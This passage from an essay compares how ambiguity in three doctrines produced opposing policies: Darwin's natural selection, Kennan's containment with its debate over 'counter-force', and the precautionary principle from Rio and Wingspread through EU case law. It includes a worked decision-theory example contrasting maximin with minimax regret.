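Here p is the share of the population with a certain trait, p′ is the share in the next generation, w₁ is the average number of offspring of those with the trait, and w₂ is the average for the rest. If half the animals have the trait and leave 1.1 offspring for every 1 that the others leave, their share rises from 50 percent to about 52.4 percent. The calculation is the same whether they leave more offspring by fighting, by surviving the cold or by sharing food. Researchers can find out which by studying each species.

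The formula has no implications for poor relief or trade unions, and nobody had the authority to settle the theory's political meaning. Ruse says opponents of evolution still argue that Darwin's ideas led straight to Nazism. He answers that Hitler's obsession was racial purity, which was not Darwin's concern, though he does not claim there were no links.

A clearer phrase would have deprived Kropotkin of a useful quotation and might have narrowed his dispute with Huxley. It would have done little to reconcile Spencer, Huxley and Wallace, because they disagreed about what society owes its weaker members and whether people can learn the answer from nature.

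### Containment and "counter-force"

In July 1947 *Foreign Affairs* published *The Sources of Soviet Conduct*, signed only "X". Readers soon learned that the author was George Kennan, who ran the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, and many took the article for official policy. Kennan (1947) argued that Soviet leaders needed a foreign enemy to justify their dictatorship. He described them as patient, pressing forward where they met weakness and drawing back where they met strength. If the West could hold them for ten or fifteen years, he thought, strains inside the Soviet system might break it up or gradually make it milder.

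George Kennan said that containment required "counter-force" at "constantly shifting geographical and political points", but he did not say what kind of force he meant. It could mean soldiers resisting Soviet pressure on a border, or loans helping an elected government resist a local communist party. He also called for "unalterable counter-force at every point" where the Russians encroached on the interests of a peaceful world, but did not list those points.

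Other passages favour a less military interpretation. Kennan warned against "threats or blustering", because a government humiliated in public may feel unable to back down. He also thought the United States could weaken communism's appeal by dealing successfully with its own problems.

The columnist Walter Lippmann read containment as a military policy and attacked it that autumn. Wright's *Mr. "X" and Containment* recounts his prediction that the policy would tie American forces down indefinitely around the Soviet border and let Moscow choose where each contest took place. According to American Foreign Relations' *Containment*, Lippmann also accused Kennan of forgetting diplomacy, arguing that hostile powers have often reached settlements without trusting each other. Critics on the right thought the policy was too weak and that it abandoned the Eastern European countries the Soviet Union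 already dominated.

The military interpretation won official support in 1950 in NSC-68, a secret report to President Truman. Its main author was Paul Nitze, who had taken over the planning staff from Kennan. NSC-68 warned that without superior military strength, containment would be "no more than a policy of bluff", and recommended a rapid build-up. Truman was reluctant to pay for this until North Korea invaded South Korea in June. He approved the report's conclusions in September, and American defence spending more than tripled within a few years.

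Lippmann and Nitze therefore understood containment in much the same way. Lippmann opposed it because he thought it would waste American power, while Nitze thought the country could afford far more power than it had. Even a perfectly clear definition of "counter-force" would not have resolved their disagreement.

Kennan protested that both had misunderstood him. In April 1948 he drafted a letter telling Lippmann that he did not know what grounds he had given for a military interpretation. He wrote that the Russians did not want to invade anyone and preferred to take over countries from within through local communists, and that the best defence was healthy political life in those countries. He never sent the letter. In his memoirs, published in 1967, he called some of the article's language careless and said he had meant "the political containment of a political threat".

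Wright doubts this, and he has a good deal of evidence. In a lecture in September 1946, Kennan listed psychological, economic, political and diplomatic weapons against Soviet pressure, but said they would be enough only if the United States kept "a preponderance of strength". The next day he spoke of containing the Russians "both militarily and politically". In January 1947 he called for a small, mobile force that could fight limited wars, and in December he suggested that the government consider sending combat troops to Greece. Several colleagues, including Nitze, told Wright they had assumed containment had a military side.

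Kennan also told an Air War College audience in April 1947 that about ten good hits with atomic bombs could practically cripple Russia's ability to make war. Wright cites this as evidence that Kennan would consider preventive war in some circumstances. Kennan objected strongly, and Wright acknowledges in *A Reply to George F. Kennan* that Kennan challenged his interpretation of this lecture and one other document. A reader's letter in the *Slavic Review*, under *Letters*, notes Kennan's point that his answer had not mentioned "preventive war". The evidence about Greece and the mobile force is safer to rely on.

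Some evidence supports Kennan too. Six days before Truman asked Congress to help Greece and Turkey in March 1947, Kennan saw a draft of the speech and objected to its promise to support free people everywhere. He also opposed any aid to Turkey. Later that month he told students that Greece should not become a precedent and that China's problems were not manageable. So he was trying to limit where containment applied before his article appeared, although the article contained no such limit.

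These facts are consistent if Kennan wanted mainly political and economic measures, backed by enough military strength to keep the Soviet Union from risking war. His 1948 draft relied on American military superiority as well as Soviet caution. When he later described containment as purely political, he left out the military part of his view, as Lippmann had left out the political part. Wright concludes more harshly that Kennan did not fully recognise what his own policy implied.

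The historian John Lewis Gaddis, in *Strategies of Containment* (1982), found a further difference between Kennan and NSC-68. Kennan wanted to defend a few strong points, above all the industrial regions of Western Europe and Japan, with whatever means suited the United States best. NSC-68 called for defending the whole perimeter, on the grounds that losing even a minor country could shake confidence everywhere. Gaddis attributes much of this difference to economics. Kennan assumed that resources were limited and that the government had to choose, while NSC-68 assumed that a growing economy could pay for much more.

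For example, suppose four industrial regions and twenty smaller countries are at risk, and defending each costs $1 billion a year. An official who believes the country can spend only $5 billion a year has to choose the five places that matter most, while one who believes it can spend $30 billion can defend all 24 without ranking them. Both could read "every point" as every point that matters and still recommend very different armies.

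Wright found no direct evidence for Kennan's later claim that he was already thinking in terms of five great industrial regions, including Russia's, when he wrote the article. This weakens Kennan's memoirs more than Gaddis's account, which also used Kennan's lectures and planning papers from the years after the article appeared. Kennan may well have worked out his limits on containment partly in response to Lippmann.

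The government first settled what containment meant in practice through its budgets and the Korean War, and Kennan had little influence over either. Gaddis shows that later presidents alternated between meeting every challenge and choosing where and how to respond. Eisenhower tried to save money by relying on nuclear weapons, whereas Kennedy and Johnson wanted forces for every kind of war. All of them called their policy containment or accepted its aims.

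Kennan's vagueness probably mattered more than Darwin's. If Kennan had said where to contain Soviet power and by what means, Lippmann would have had to write a different attack, and officials who wanted a military build-up would have found the article less useful. But those officials could have made their case from the Soviet atomic test of 1949 and the invasion of South Korea without citing him.

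### Precaution and "full scientific certainty"

A precautionary principle is a rule for dealing with a possible danger that scientists have not proved. The idea entered German environmental law in the 1970s. Its supporters point to cases such as asbestos, where governments waited for proof of harm until many people had already breathed in the fibres.

At the 1992 Earth Summit, governments agreed in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is not a reason for postponing cost-effective measures to protect the environment. Six years later, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and issued a more demanding version. Under their statement, when an activity threatens harm, "precautionary measures should be taken" even without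 full proof, and whoever proposes the activity should bear the burden of proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* prints both versions.

*Five charges against the precautionary principle* (Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, 2002) argues that the Rio and Wingspread versions are different kinds of rule. The Rio version restricts arguments, while the Wingspread version requires action. Suppose a factory wants to release a new chemical into a river, and a few fish have died downstream of a trial release. Under Rio, an official cannot reject a cheap filter on the grounds that nobody has proved the chemical killed the fish, but she can reject it because it would not work. Under Wingspread, she has to take some precaution, and the company has to provide the evidence that the chemical is safe.

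These are two of many versions; by 1999 the philosopher Per Sandin had counted 19. Most follow the same pattern: if there is a threat, and it is uncertain, some kind of action is mandatory. Sandin and colleagues point out that nobody can apply this pattern without deciding which threats count, how much evidence is enough, what kinds of action qualify, and whether the action is compulsory or just permitted.

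People's interests can affect which version of the precautionary principle they prefer. Sandin and colleagues note that in 1995 the European Chemical Industry Council endorsed a version that prescribed action, but by 1999 it had moved to one that only restricted arguments. The industry could keep supporting "precaution" while accepting a much weaker duty.

Even people who agree on the facts and on how bad each outcome would be can disagree about what caution requires. In an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, adding iron acetate to a dying lake might save it, but would do some harm to animals that drink the water. One group of scientists thinks the lake will survive only with treatment, another thinks it will recover by itself, and a third thinks it will die in any case. Hansson assigns a value of −12 to the death of the lake and −5 to the harm from the treatment.

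| | Treatment needed | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

One rule, maximin, selects the option with the least bad worst outcome. The worst outcome is −17 with treatment and −12 without it, so maximin favours doing nothing. Another rule, minimax regret, compares each result with the best one possible in the same circumstances and selects the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall. Adding iron acetate can fall short by at most 5, while doing nothing can fall short by 7 because the treatment might have saved the lake, so minimax regret favours treatment.

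Hansson prefers maximin because he takes precaution to mean avoiding the worst outcome. Others prefer minimax regret because it also takes account of the benefits people give up. The two sides can agree on the facts and on the value of each outcome and still reach different conclusions, so this is a particularly clear case where the interpretation of a principle determines the policy.

Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. For instance, a country might ban a genetically modified rice because its health effects are unknown, but the ban could harm children who lack the vitamins the rice would have supplied. Sunstein thought the principle seems to guide people only because they fear some dangers much more vividly than others and ignore the risks on one side.

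Other critics had made a simpler version of this charge, that any action, or a decision not to act, might have terrible consequences that nobody has foreseen. Sandin and colleagues call this a misunderstanding, because they could find no authoritative version of the precautionary principle that requires precautions without particular evidence of a hazard. They also suggest ignoring risks below a very low threshold. Their example is an imaginary food colouring that gives each person who eats it a 1 in 10¹⁹ chance of cancer over a 70-year life. If eight billion people ate it all their lives, the chance of even one resulting case would be less than one in a billion.

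A threshold resolves the food colouring case, but not the rice case if both dangers are credible. Sandin and colleagues answer that decision-makers go wrong in such cases by looking at the problem too narrowly, and that other decision rules have the same fault. This is fair, but they concede part of Sunstein's point, because regulators who look at every danger still need some other way to choose between them. Stirling (2016) complains that critics often pay little attention to the form precaution takes in a given setting. His complaint applies to critics who attack the bare slogan, and European Union law provides a more definite version to assess.

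The European Union put the precautionary principle into its founding treaty in 1992 without defining it. In February 2000 the European Commission explained how it intended to apply the principle, which it said covered human, animal and plant health as well as the environment. Officials should begin with as complete a scientific evaluation as possible and act only where there are reasonable grounds for concern. Their measures should be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, consistent with earlier measures and non-discriminatory. They should also examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and review their decision when new evidence appears.

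The EU's courts then worked out the details through particular cases:

- In September 2002, in a case brought by the drug company Pfizer, the Court of First Instance upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed. It accepted that the authorities could act before they had full proof, but ruled out measures against purely hypothetical risks.
- Two months later, in *Artegodan*, the same court called precaution a general principle of European law. It nevertheless overturned the Commission's withdrawal of several slimming drugs, partly because there was no new scientific evidence against them.
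- In 2018 the court, by then called the General Court, upheld restrictions on three insecticides that might harm bees. On the same day it overturned most of the restrictions on another, fipronil, because the Commission had not assessed the effects of acting and of not acting.

In these rulings, the judges used the principle to uphold some restrictions and rejected others, which largely answers the charge that it forbids everything. The rulings also moved the principle closer to the ordinary weighing of risks that some of its supporters had hoped to replace. Sandin and colleagues had expected practice to make the principle somewhat more precise, because courts and official guidance had done so for older rules that were just as vague.

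Many governments negotiated the Rio Declaration, so no single author could protest, as Kennan did, that everyone had misunderstood. The English text uses "precautionary approach", while the Swedish text uses the word for "precautionary principle". Many environmental groups still use the term for rules stricter than European law. The courts' interpretation binds nobody outside the European Union. In a 1998 dispute over European restrictions on hormone-treated beef, the World Trade Organization's appeal judges declined to decide whether precaution had become a general rule of international law.

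Some disputes about precaution still depend on bridging premises. *Precaution*, a taxonomy of interpretations of the principle, notes that people can use the principle to justify either regulating a technology or leaving it alone. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner thinks maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, is reasonable only under certain conditions, including that people cannot estimate the probabilities, care little about what more they could gain by taking the risk, and face an unacceptable but realistic danger. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks people who argue about climate change mostly disagree about whether these conditions hold, not about what the rule means.

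### What the three cases have in common

Each text contained a qualification that many readers later ignored. Darwin's was the word "metaphorical", Kennan's was his warning against threats, and the Rio Declaration's was the requirement that measures be cost-effective. Readers who already favored a policy had little reason to repeat a qualification that made the text less useful to them. Opponents could ignore the qualification too, as Lippmann ignored Kennan's, because an extreme version of a doctrine is easier to attack.

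Darwin's and Kennan's own explanations did not restore these qualifications. Darwin gave his in private letters, and Kennan published his twenty years after his article, when the policy was long established. An earlier explanation might have worked better, but not if readers wanted something else from the text. Kennan tried and failed to stop Truman from making his sweeping promise.

The cases differ in who could settle the meaning, because the doctrines are different kinds of statement.

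| Doctrine | Kind of statement | Who could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | A theory about nature | Biologists could settle the science, but nobody could settle its political meaning |
| Containment | Advice to a government | Each president, while in office |
| Precaution | A rule for regulators | Courts, within their own territory |

The three doctrines also differ in how much their wording affected policy. Wording mattered most for precaution, because a regulator may have to follow the text, and one reading can require a measure that another leaves optional. It mattered less for containment, because the government could change its policy without changing the word. It mattered least for the politics of natural selection, because Spencer formed his view before Darwin published the theory.

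Vague wording also had benefits. Governments that could not have agreed on how much evidence should trigger a ban could still sign the Rio Declaration, and regulators and judges worked out an answer later. Darwin's broad term let him describe dogs, desert plants and mistletoe as examples of one process before anyone had the mathematics to do so. The vagueness of Kennan's "every point" seems to have helped only the advocates of particular policies.

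These three cases show that an ambiguous doctrine can lead to opposed policies, but not how often that happens. They are famous partly because people fought over their meaning, so they almost certainly make ambiguity look more troublesome than it is. Doctors have long repeated the advice "do no harm," which would forbid surgery if they took it literally, yet surgeons and physicians have not split into hostile camps over it. A fairer study would choose many doctrines before looking at their outcomes, then compare the vague ones with the precise ones.

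The evidence about motives is also thin. Ruse and Wright rely on what a few famous men wrote, and thousands of other readers left no record of why they found a phrase convincing. Any claim that a clearer article in 1947 would have changed American policy is also a guess, because it can't be tested.
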